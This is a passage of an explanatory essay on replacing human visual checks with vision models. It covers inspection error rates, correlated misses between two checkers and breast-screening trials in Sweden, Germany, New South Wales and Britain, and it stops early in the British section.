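# Replacing human visual checks with vision models in safety procedures

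## What a visual check does and how often people get it wrong

A visual check is a step in a procedure where a person or machine looks to confirm a stated condition before work continues. Safety procedures contain many such checks. For example, a radiologist examines a mammogram for signs of cancer, a factory inspector holds a vial of injectable medicine against the light to look for glass, and a railway inspector confirms that a stretch of track is fit for trains. People have long done these checks by eye, but a camera and a vision model can now do some or all of the looking.

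A vision model is a trained program that takes an image and returns a judgement. Some are fixed-category classifiers, which sort images into a short list of outcomes their builders chose, such as "crack" and "no crack". Others are vision-language models, which are general models that take images and text and answer in text, so a user can ask about a defect that nobody listed in advance. Both kinds can lose accuracy under distribution shift, when the images in use differ from those used to build or tune the model, even if only because the camera is new.

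Whether replacing a human visual check with a vision model makes a procedure safer depends on how accurate the model is, how accurate the person was, and what else the person was doing while looking. Designers of procedures tend to overestimate the person's accuracy.

### Four functions of one check

Steel cables connect an aircraft's cockpit controls to the moving surfaces on its wings and tail, and these cables can fray. *Good Practices in Visual Inspection* (Drury and Watson, 2002), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how inspectors check for fraying by sliding a rag along the cable to see whether the rag snags.

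The written purpose of inspecting an aircraft cable is to find frayed strands, but the inspection also serves three other functions. The inspector may notice other problems, such as the smell of leaking fluid or an overheated pivot, the sound of a bad bearing, or a missing fastener nearby. Work stops, and the aircraft does not leave until the inspector has finished. The inspector also signs for the result, so investigators know whom to ask if the cable later breaks. A camera with a model trained on pictures of frayed cable replaces only the search for frayed strands. An airline that wants the other three functions has to provide for them some other way.

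Drury and Watson see the defining strength of human visual inspection as the range of faults it can detect. They contrast it with an eddy-current probe, which finds cracks by the way they disturb electric currents in metal. The probe is very reliable for the kind of crack it was designed to find, but it may miss cracks around fastener holes unless someone changes the probe or the procedure. The eye can detect almost any departure from a correct structure, though often only once the fault is fairly large. A fixed-category classifier works on pictures, but its narrow range makes it more like the probe than the eye.

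Radiologists also report incidental findings, which are things that may matter clinically but that they were not looking for, such as a lung nodule on a scan for pneumonia. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of research on how clinicians read images, notes that radiologists seldom find these by luck. They train to find them and may follow search routines designed for the purpose. Many incidental findings turn out to need no action, and reporting them causes worry and unnecessary care, but failing to report one that mattered is a common ground for malpractice suits. A hospital that replaces a reader with a single-purpose model therefore changes its policy on incidental findings, whether or not anyone intended it.

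The rag on the cable is also an example of an unwritten cue, something an experienced checker notices and uses but the written procedure does not name. Drury and Watson observe that "visual" inspection in aviation is the default category for any inspection without a specialised instrument. Inspectors try to wiggle fasteners with their fingers, and they feel for slack in hinges and engine blades. A work card that calls only for a visual inspection does not list these checks. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". This is a practical problem for a vision model, because a photograph does not record the snag of a rag.

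Written procedures can be vague about how to look. Drury and Watson found that manufacturers define a "general visual inspection" differently and divide inspection into different levels of intensity. An experienced inspector uses judgement where the procedure is vague, but whoever trains a model has to provide labelled examples, and so has to decide what counts as a defect before training starts. This vagueness matters in aviation, where 561 of 901 inspection orders that the Federal Aviation Administration issued between 1995 and 1999 specified visual inspection.

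### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A miss, or false negative, is a defect or disease that the checker fails to flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a sound item or healthy person that the checker flags. Sensitivity is the share of true defects that the checker flags, so a checker with a sensitivity of 80% misses 20% of them. Specificity is the share of sound items that the checker passes.

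Many vision models give each image a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the model flags the item. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Sensitivity therefore means little without specificity, since a checker that flags every item never misses a defect. People have thresholds too, but these can't be read directly, and they shift. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) notes that inspectors with too little time miss defects and those with too much raise false alarms.

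*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports an experiment in which 82 working inspectors examined 140 nuclear weapons parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, a sensitivity slightly above the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones, for a specificity of 65%.

The effect of these error rates in production depends on how common defects are. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 parts and 1 in 100 is defective. They would catch 85 of the 100 defective parts and pass the other 15. They would also scrap 3,465 of the 9,900 good parts, so only about one rejected part in 42 would be defective. A weapons programme might accept that many false rejections, but a screening service could not accept recalling a third of all healthy women for further tests.

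### The human baseline

Across industries, the usual figure for error rates is 20% to 30% on most inspection tasks. It comes from a 1975 study by Drury and Fox, and See and colleagues still relied on it four decades later. The best rate, about one error in a thousand, applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Misses are much more common than false alarms, so the weapons-parts result is unusual. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) concludes from a review of research since the 1950s that no defect is detected by every inspector and that an inspector's detection of defects varies over time.

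The 20–30% range is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate because it pools very different tasks, and results can vary widely even within one task. In early data from the weapons experiment, which used small foil tabs, accuracy ranged from roughly 10% for some defect types to 90% for others. For liquid penetrant testing, in which a dye seeps into surface cracks and an inspector looks for the marks, See and colleagues cite detection rates of around 50%. To tell whether a model is more accurate than the person it would replace, a workplace needs to know that person's accuracy on the same defect in the same setting, and few workplaces have this figure. See and colleagues add that engineers who write inspection procedures often assume the inspector will be right every time.

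Drury and Watson divide an inspection into five stages. The inspector initiates the task (reads the card, gathers the tools), gains access to the area, searches it, decides whether anything found is a defect, and responds by recording or repairing it. Search and decision are the hardest, and an inspector can miss a crack at either stage, by not seeing it or by judging it to be a scratch. In a hypothetical case where the inspector sees 85% of defects and correctly judges 95% of those, overall sensitivity is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%. The two-stage model behind this calculation has good support. See and colleagues report that its predictions correlated with observed hits and false alarms at better than 0.8 in all but one of 11 data sets.

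Search is the stage most likely to go wrong, and the one where a model has its clearest advantage. A program processes every part of an image the same way in its eighth hour as in its first. People tire, and See and colleagues repeat a recommendation that nobody inspect continuously for more than two hours. Careful hiring does not solve the problem either. Ann Speed, one of See's co-authors, tested more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners over seven studies for traits that might predict accuracy, including intelligence, spatial reasoning and eyesight. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

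The US Federal Highway Administration had relied on visual inspection of highway bridges since it set national standards in 1971, but had never fully tested how reliable it was. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (Moore, Phares and colleagues, 2001) reports a study in which 49 state inspectors did the same set of tasks on seven real bridges with identical tools. In routine inspections, they gave each part of a bridge a condition rating, a number for how far it had deteriorated. On average, a single part received four or five different ratings. The researchers' statistical model of the results predicts that only 68% of ratings fall within one point of the average.

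The results of the in-depth inspections were worse. These are slow, close examinations, often from a lift, that agencies order specifically to find defects such as cracks in welds. Inspectors correctly identified the crack indications in only 3.9% of the weld inspections. Many in-depth inspections found nothing beyond what a routine inspection would have.

The 96% miss rate for bridge inspectors applies to one kind of fine defect, not to all defects. Still, the inspectors were professionals and knew that observers were watching them. Results varied with things no procedure mentions, including wind speed, fear of traffic, comfort with heights, and whether the inspector used a flashlight. Only two of the states that answered a survey said their inspectors had their eyesight tested.

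Drury and Watson describe a trial in which some inspectors missed some very large cracks. Ten practising inspectors searched the fuselage of a retired Boeing 737 for cracks and corrosion. Engineers usually expect the chance of detection to climb towards 100% as crack length increases, but in this trial it appeared to level off below that.

### Rare and unexpected defects

Safety checks mostly look for things that are rarely there, and people are worse at finding rare things. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes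 a much larger sample of about 200 million trials from a phone game about airport screening. Players found the more common forbidden items 92% of the time and the rarest ones 27%.

The most important test studied professionals in a hospital rather than volunteers or gamers. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. They added them slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted one. Later, six of the 14 read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, knowing that it was an experiment. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in the session, where half the cases were positive. All six readers found seven of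 the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, since one was real work and the other a test. They argue that motivation should have worked against the effect they found, because readers would take more care with apparently real patients, and that the pattern matches laboratory results. The false-alarm rate gives them slight support. It was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the test session, a difference that was not statistically significant but was in the direction expected if readers had a higher threshold for calling something cancer in the clinic. Fleck and Mitroff instead attribute the laboratory effect to people getting used to pressing "absent" and doing so too fast, but this explanation fits quick key-presses better than radiologists filing reports.

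This finding makes it harder to compare people and models. Test sets commonly contain a far higher share of positives than daily work does, because collecting thousands of normal cases for each cancer is expensive. On such a set, the radiologists in this study would have missed 12% of the cancers, but they missed 30% of the same cancers at work. A model with a fixed threshold does not become less likely to flag an image because the last 300 were normal. So such a test can overstate the share of positives that people catch at work, and a model that only equals people on the test might find more than they do in use. The model could also do worse in use for other reasons, such as distribution shift.

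Unexpected things are harder still to notice, even when they are large. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, a task they did routinely. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and 83% of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something in plain view while absorbed in a task.

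Radiologists don't look for gorillas in their work, which limits what the experiment can show about patients. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a later review, found five studies of the effect in radiology, some of which used clinically important unexpected findings, such as a large breast mass. Together with the training in incidental findings, this evidence suggests that people do notice things outside the task, but less reliably than their employers might hope. Four of the 24 radiologists saw the gorilla, while a classifier whose only categories are "nodule" and "no nodule" has no way to report one.

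### What a second person adds

Because single checks fail so often, many procedures require two. In safety-critical industries, independent verification means that a second qualified person determines the condition without relying on the first person's answer. Medical screening programmes use a version called double reading, in which two readers judge the same image. If they disagree, the image goes to a further review, called arbitration.

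In practice, double-checks are often not independent. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports on 298 nurses who were observed giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. For each dose, an observer recorded whether a second nurse checked it independently or the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that might influence the other. Nurses double-checked almost all of the 3,563 doses for which hospital policy required it, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent, and 92.5% were primed.

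These required checks made no detectable difference. The odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are consistent with either a moderate benefit or a slight harm. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses. Where policy left the choice to nurses, the doses they double-checked had fewer errors, with odds 0.71 times those of the doses they didn't. Perhaps nurses pay more attention to a check when they choose to do it, or the nurses who choose to check may be more careful people. An observational study cannot separate these explanations. The sample included only 36 independent checks, so Westbrook and colleagues could conclude almost nothing about how well such checks work.

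*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 drug errors that were made before the double-check and had not yet reached the patient. The double-check stopped none of them. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the faulty step together and did not notice the error. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per thousand medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one, though the original researchers questioned whether the difference was clinically relevant. The oncology study also lists diffusion of responsibility as a known drawback of double-checks. Records do not help much in telling good checks from bad. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that a documented check may not have been independent.

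### The arithmetic of two checkers

Two inspections that each find 90% of defects will together find 99% only if they are independent, so that the chance of both missing a defect is 0.1 × 0.1. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections*, a short technical note, explains that this common calculation is often wrong because looking at one object twice is hardly the same as looking at two objects. Failures are correlated when two checks, or many sites, miss the same item more often than they would if their errors were independent.

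A formula captures the effect. Let one checker miss a share *a* of defects and the other a share *b*. Score each defect 1 for a checker who misses it and 0 for a checker who finds it. The correlation *r* between the two sets of scores measures how far the misses fall on the same defects, with 0 for no more overlap than chance would give and 1 for identical misses. Multiply the two scores for each defect, and the product is 1 only when both checkers miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is *r* times the two standard deviations, √(a(1−a)) and √(b(1−b)). Hence:

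P(both miss) = ab + r × √(a(1−a)b(1−b))

The table applies it to two people and to a person paired with a more accurate model. The correlations are illustrative and do not come from any workplace.

| Pair | Each misses | r | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20% and 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Two people | 20% and 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| Person and model | 20% and 10% | 0 | 2% |
| Person and model | 20% and 10% | 0.5 | 8% |
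| Person and model | 20% and 10% | 0.67 | 10% |

Replacing one of two human checkers with a more accurate model can make the pair miss more defects. The model here misses half as many defects as the person it replaces, yet at a correlation of 0.5 with the remaining person, the pair misses 8%, twice as many as two independent people would. Whether the change makes things worse depends on how independent the two people were. If their correlation was 0.3, they were already missing 8.8%, so the model is a slight improvement. In that case, the model makes the pair worse only if its correlation with the remaining person exceeds about 0.57, compared with about 0.17 if the two people were fully independent. The last row shows the extreme case, in which the person misses every defect the model misses and so adds nothing to what the model finds.

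Comparing the checkers' overall accuracy cannot reveal any of this. To measure *r*, someone has to record which defects each checker missed.

The formula also shows that *Repeated Inspections* goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that repeated inspections will not improve the chance of detection. That is true only when *r* equals 1. Two inspections that each find 90%, with a correlation of 0.5, together find 94.5%, compared with 99% if they were independent.

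Two inspectors tend to miss the same defects even when they work separately and never communicate, because some defects are harder to see. Suppose 80% of defects are easy and each inspector misses 10% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each inspector misses 60% of them. Each inspector then misses 20% of all defects. If they work separately, 1% of the easy defects and 36% of the hard ones get past both inspectors. That is 8% of all defects, double the 4% expected from multiplying the two overall miss rates. The correlation between their misses is 0.25, and it comes entirely from the difference in difficulty.

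A second look corrects lapses of attention but helps much less when the target is hard to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, reports an experiment in which 22 people searched for letter Ts among Ls and saw every display twice. When a display held two high-contrast Ts, they made a miss on both viewings 4.8% of the time, about what random lapses would produce. When one of the two Ts was faint, the figure was 17.8%.

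When a person and a model check the same items, *r* depends largely on whether the same items are hard for both. It will be high if both miss faint, low-contrast defects, but may be close to zero if the person misses defects when tired and the model misses them in unusual lighting. In the bridge study, inspectors who spotted small, detailed defects on one bridge tended to do so on others, and those who spotted gross distortions were similarly consistent. Pairing inspectors with different strengths should therefore catch more defects than pairing similar ones, and for the same reason it is better to choose a model whose weaknesses differ from the person's. Running one fixed classifier twice on the same image gains nothing, because it will give the same answer. These calculations assume that each checker's miss rate is fixed, although a person may look less carefully once a model is also checking.

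A second checker also produces false alarms. If either can reject a part, two independent inspectors, each with the 35% false-alarm rate from the weapons-parts experiment, would together reject 58% of good parts. In that experiment, See also tried to limit second inspections by sending the second inspector only the parts the first was unsure about. Early results looked hopeful, but the final analysis showed that the scheme was neither effective nor efficient. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), a mathematical study of how best to combine two inspectors, found that two did better than one and that the rule for combining their verdicts changed performance by only 5% to 10%.

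### One model at many sites

Correlation between errors at different workplaces also matters. Suppose a new type of defect reaches 100 factories, each with its own inspector. If each inspector independently has a 20% chance of missing it, about 20 factories will miss it. The standard deviation is 4, so anything from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising. The chance that all 100 miss it is too small to need planning for.

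If all 100 factories use the same model, and there is a 20% chance that the model cannot detect the new defect, the expected number of factories that miss it is still 20. But there is an 80% chance that every factory catches the defect, which would almost never happen with independent inspectors, and a 20% chance that every factory misses it.

If the sites do not affect one another and each miss does the same harm, separate inspectors and a shared model cause equal harm on average. The case against the shared model is that sites can warn each other only if some of them find the defect. With separate inspectors, about 80 factories find the new defect, and any of them can warn the remaining 20. If a shared model cannot detect it, no factory has anything to report, and the defect may go unnoticed until someone is injured. However, a single update can then fix the problem at all 100 sites, whereas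 retraining 100 inspectors takes much longer.

Real arrangements fall between these extremes. Inspectors who learned from the same manual share some blind spots, and a single model will not behave identically at 100 sites with different cameras. The standard deviation of the number of failing sites is the square root of n × p(1−p) × (1 + (n−1)r), where *n* is the number of sites, *p* the chance that any one of them misses and *r* the correlation between any two. With 100 sites and a 20% chance of a miss, the standard deviation is 4 when *r* is 0 and 40 when *r* is 1. A correlation of 0.05 raises it to about 10. Keeping independent inspectors at a few sites would make it much less likely that every site misses a defect. If five of the 100 factories kept inspectors who each miss the defect 20% of the time, the chance that all five would miss it is about 1 in 3,000.

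## Breast screening in Sweden and New South Wales: a model in place of one reader

Double reading is standard in breast screening programmes across Europe, so a model that replaces one reader there becomes one of two independent checkers. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes double reading at Capio Sankt Göran (St Göran), a Stockholm hospital. Two readers examine the images independently. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. This consensus discussion settles disagreements between the readers, as arbitration does, but it also covers cases that both readers flagged.

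Women whose mammograms look normal don't get biopsies, so a screening programme can't count the cancers it missed until interval cancers appear. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The programme's sensitivity is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study, reports a sensitivity of 70% to 72% for Germany's programme between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

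An interval cancer is not always a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82, where the tumour was either invisible or had not yet grown. The interval cancer rate still matters because these cancers are typically aggressive. Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, calls the rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*.

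A screening programme can use a model in three ways. The model can assist a reader by marking suspicious areas on the image. It can triage examinations by risk, so that two radiologists read the riskiest and one reads the rest. Or it can replace a reader, with its assessment counting as much as a radiologist's. Evidence for one use does not carry over to another, because a radiologist can overrule a misleading mark but can't notice anything in an image they never open.

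### ScreenTrustCAD: three readers for every woman

The ScreenTrustCAD study ran at St Göran from April 2021 to June 2022 and included 55,581 women. Two radiologists and a model, Insight MMG from the South Korean company Lunit, assessed each examination separately, and a flag from any of the three sent it to a consensus discussion. This paired design compares different readers on the same women. Dembrower and colleagues knew which readers had flagged each cancer, so they could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

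| Readers | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the model | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The model alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the model | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the model found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with an uncertainty range of 0% to 9%. The model alone flagged 19 cancers and the second radiologist alone flagged eight, for a net gain of 11. A hospital that replaces the second radiologist with the model should expect to miss some cancers that the radiologist would have caught, even if it finds more overall.

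The radiologist and the model also flagged 21% more examinations than two radiologists did, but their flags led to 4% fewer recalls because radiologists in the consensus discussions rejected most of the model's flags. Of the 1,898 examinations that only the model flagged, the discussions led to recalls for 87 women, 19 of whom had cancer. The figures for the model alone depend on the same discussions, so they do not show how the model would perform without a radiologist.

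AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a later analysis that grouped recalls by who had flagged the woman. Radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the model, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by one radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. Radiologists in the discussion could see that two colleagues had found nothing, and Dembrower and colleagues suspect that this made them more likely to dismiss the model's flags. If so, the study understates what the model can find. But the radiologists may instead have been good at picking out the few flags that mattered. To settle this, researchers would need to know how many of the 1,811 women who were flagged only by the model, and not recalled, later developed cancer.

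The hospital's own account, Capio S:t Göran's *10 ganger fler cancerfall hittas nar ai har flaggat en mammografiundersokning*, has a headline about finding ten times more cancers when the model has flagged an examination. That figure compares the shares of recalled women who had cancer, not the total number of cancers the hospital found. Of the women whom one radiologist and the model had flagged, 25% had cancer, compared with 2.5% of those whom both radiologists but not the model had flagged.

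Dembrower and colleagues set the model's threshold using 6,625 older examinations, aiming for 2% more cancers than two radiologists would find. In use, the increase was larger than they intended, and they conclude that a hospital may need to recalibrate the threshold after installing a model. They excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software on images with implants. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's study costs.

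The paired design cannot compare interval cancers between combinations of readers. Two radiologists and the model read every woman's mammograms, and doctors followed up cancers that only the model had caught. Those cancers therefore could not appear later as interval cancers that the two radiologists had missed.

### St Göran after the swap

In June 2023, St Göran replaced one of its two initial readers with the model. A Lunit release published by Imaging Technology News (2024) compared the nine months from July 2018 with the nine months from July 2023. Recalls fell from 2.8% of women to 2.5%, and reading time fell by 36%. Dembrower said the wait for a clinical mammogram, previously five to six weeks, had gone.

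The results for cancer detection are less clear. The release reports a 15% rise, from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, a report of Dembrower's conference talk, gives the same rates, but its counts are 93 cancers among 16,217 women before the change and 154 among 26,629 after it. Those counts work out to almost the same rate, 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000. Even a 15% difference could easily be due to chance with so few cancers.

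Nicholls reports later figures from Dembrower in *One AI, one radiologist* (2026), including a 26% fall in recalls and a 12.2% rise in detection. These are consistent with the earlier results, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from anything else that changed. The two periods in the earlier comparison were five years apart, with a pandemic in between, and the women attending or the radiologists reading may have differed.

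Dembrower said in December 2024 that she expected results on interval cancers by June 2025, but Nicholls's account from January 2026 includes none. St Göran has shown that a hospital can run screening with one radiologist and a model for years and recall fewer women, but it has not yet shown whether this arrangement misses fewer cancers.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The best evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of combined triage and assistance at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and early results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned about 105,900 women to standard double reading or to reading with the Transpara model.

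Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but could see Transpara's marks on suspicious areas only when they had nearly finished reading. They were instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled 38.9% of this group. Transpara failed to analyse 342 examinations, and two radiologists read these in the usual way.

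Showing the score first was meant to change how radiologists read. Evans and colleagues had found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, and MASAI's triage gathered many of the likely cancers into a small group where they were less rare. Hernström and colleagues hoped that knowing this would make readers more alert in the high-risk group and less prone to false alarms elsewhere. The danger is that a cancer with a low score may be missed, because its only reader has already been told that the risk is low.

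Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the model group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They still found more cancers in the model group, 338 compared with 262, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, radiologists found fewer cases of invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the model group (31) than in the control group (40). That difference may be chance, but it is worth monitoring, because if the model tends to score a type of cancer low, only one radiologist would read those mammograms at every site.

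The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | With the model | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the model passed narrowly. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, called the 12% reduction clinically relevant in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). A real reduction of that size would be, but the trial cannot rule out that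 there was none. Fewer of the interval cancers in the model group were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than 20 mm (38 compared with 48). These counts are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues offer them only as description.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it needs careful interpretation. The rates imply 82 interval cancers in the model group and 93 in the control group, so the sensitivities are 338/(338 + 82) and 262/(262 + 93). Screening found 76 more cancers in the model group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have put similar numbers of cancers in the two groups, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the model group and 355 in the control group.

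Many of the 65 additional cancers probably had counterparts in the control group that would be found at a later screening round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment. Either kind raises measured sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers (slow-growing cancers that have not invaded nearby tissue), which counts against overdiagnosis. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, with 100 in the model group compared with 67 in the control group. Results from the next round would help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the model group.

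At least one radiologist read every image in MASAI, so the trial did not test removing people from screening. It also cannot separate the effect of triage from that of the marks and scores. Using fewer readers is unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the gain probably came from the help the remaining readers received. That may be why detection rose by 29% in MASAI but by only 4% in ScreenTrustCAD, where the initial readers could not see the model's output, although the two studies also used different software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, calculates an average across these two studies and a Korean one, but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

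MASAI tested one AI model in one region, with one make of mammography machine, and most of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Its results may not hold for a programme with different equipment or less experienced radiologists.

Germany's PRAIM study covered more sites but had a weaker design. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women at 12 sites, where radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a model. The model labelled some examinations as normal and alerted radiologists who were about to pass one it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists tended to use it on easier cases. It rated 59% of the examinations in the model group as normal, compared with 53% of the others.

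Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this difference and for which radiologists read each case. After adjustment, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the model and 5.7 without it, while recalls were slightly lower with the model, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Before adjustment, recalls had been clearly higher with the model, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. The adjustment held up in several checks, but a finding that changes direction after adjustment is less secure than one from a randomised trial.

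### New South Wales and the meaning of fewer recalls

BreastScreen NSW, the public breast screening programme in New South Wales, Australia, began using a model in late 2024. NSW Health's launch statement, *BreastScreen NSW introduces machine reading technology in an Australian first* (2024), says the model will read only selected images and at least one radiologist will read every woman's images. BreastScreen NSW's *New machine reading technology* (2024) names the software as Lunit's Insight MMG, which St Göran also uses. Women cannot opt out of its use, and up to three radiologists may review a case.

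The programme describes the software as supporting radiologists. But the software now also replaces one of the two radiologists who used to read each examination, according to Rough (2026) in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*.

At first, the model read selected images from women aged 50 to 59. About a year later, the state extended it to everyone attending for the first time. The title of the announcement, NSW Government's *BreastScreen NSW expands machine reading to all women following a successful roll out*, suggests a wider expansion than the text describes. By the time of the announcement, the model had read more than 19,000 images and, by the government's count, detected more than 130 cancers. The government does not say how many of these the radiologist also found.

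The main benefit the government reports is fewer recalls. It predicted that about 500 fewer women would need further tests by the end of 2025, a 20% reduction. First-time attenders are a sensible group to start with because they have the most false alarms. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled about 95 in 1,000 women at a first screening and 26 in 1,000 at later ones.

Fewer recalls spare healthy women worry and sometimes a needle biopsy, but a programme can also reduce recalls by missing cancers. In ScreenTrustCAD, 3.4% of the women whom St Göran recalled on one radiologist's flag alone had cancer. If the 500 women in New South Wales are similar, about 17 of them would have cancer. The model may make up for missing these by finding cancers that the radiologist it replaces would have missed, as it did in Stockholm, but the published figures can't show whether it does. When a programme finds about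 130 cancers, chance typically moves the count up or down by about 11, so a net loss of ten would be hard to notice.

The government says the change has not compromised cancer detection rates, but it gives no rates for comparison. Earlier research gives some reason to check this claim. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, an Australian study that applied a model to past BreastScreen examinations, found that replacing one radiologist with the model lowered recalls but also slightly lowered cancer detection. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that the effect of using a model as an independent reader ranged from a 20% fall in recalls to a 90% rise, depending partly on how programmes settled disagreements.

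None of the state's announcements includes interval cancer figures. The first women whose images the model read did not reach the two-year mark until the end of November 2026, and most of the expanded group will reach it in late 2027 or after. Official statistics take even longer. *A6b Program sensitivity*, from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's 2025 report, covers women who attended between 2018 and 2020. Sensitivity in New South Wales was 94.4% at a first screening and 88.6% at later ones. These figures are much higher than MASAI's partly because they count only the interval cancers that appeared within 12 months.

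So the state can reasonably claim a benefit for healthy women once it publishes actual recall figures, but it can't yet claim that the new arrangement catches cancer as well as the old one. The first interval cancer data may not be enough to show whether it does. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 19,000 women would have about 33 interval cancers in two years. A 20% increase would add fewer than seven, close to the variation expected from chance, which is why MASAI needed 100,000 women.

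BreastScreen NSW could get some evidence sooner by having a second radiologist read a random sample of the examinations that only one radiologist now reads. Any cancers that only the second radiologist flagged would be found within weeks. The sample would have to be large, since there were only eight such cancers among the 55,581 examinations in ScreenTrustCAD.

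## Breast screening in Britain: which cancers each reader misses

The results from Stockholm and New South Wales are mostly totals of cancers found and women recalled. Three studies from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), all published on 10 March 2026, give more detail on individual cancers and on what happens after a model flags a mammogram. The NHS invites women aged 50 to about 70 for a mammogram every three years. Its rules require two people to read each one, and some readers are specially trained radiographers rather than radiologists.

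### How far human and model misses overlap

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google model on the stored mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services. Most of the images dated from 2015 and 2016, so the researchers could look up what happened to each woman over the next 39 months, including the next screening round. They counted 2,001 cancers, of which 876 were caught at the original screening, 336 were interval cancers, and 789 were found at the next round.

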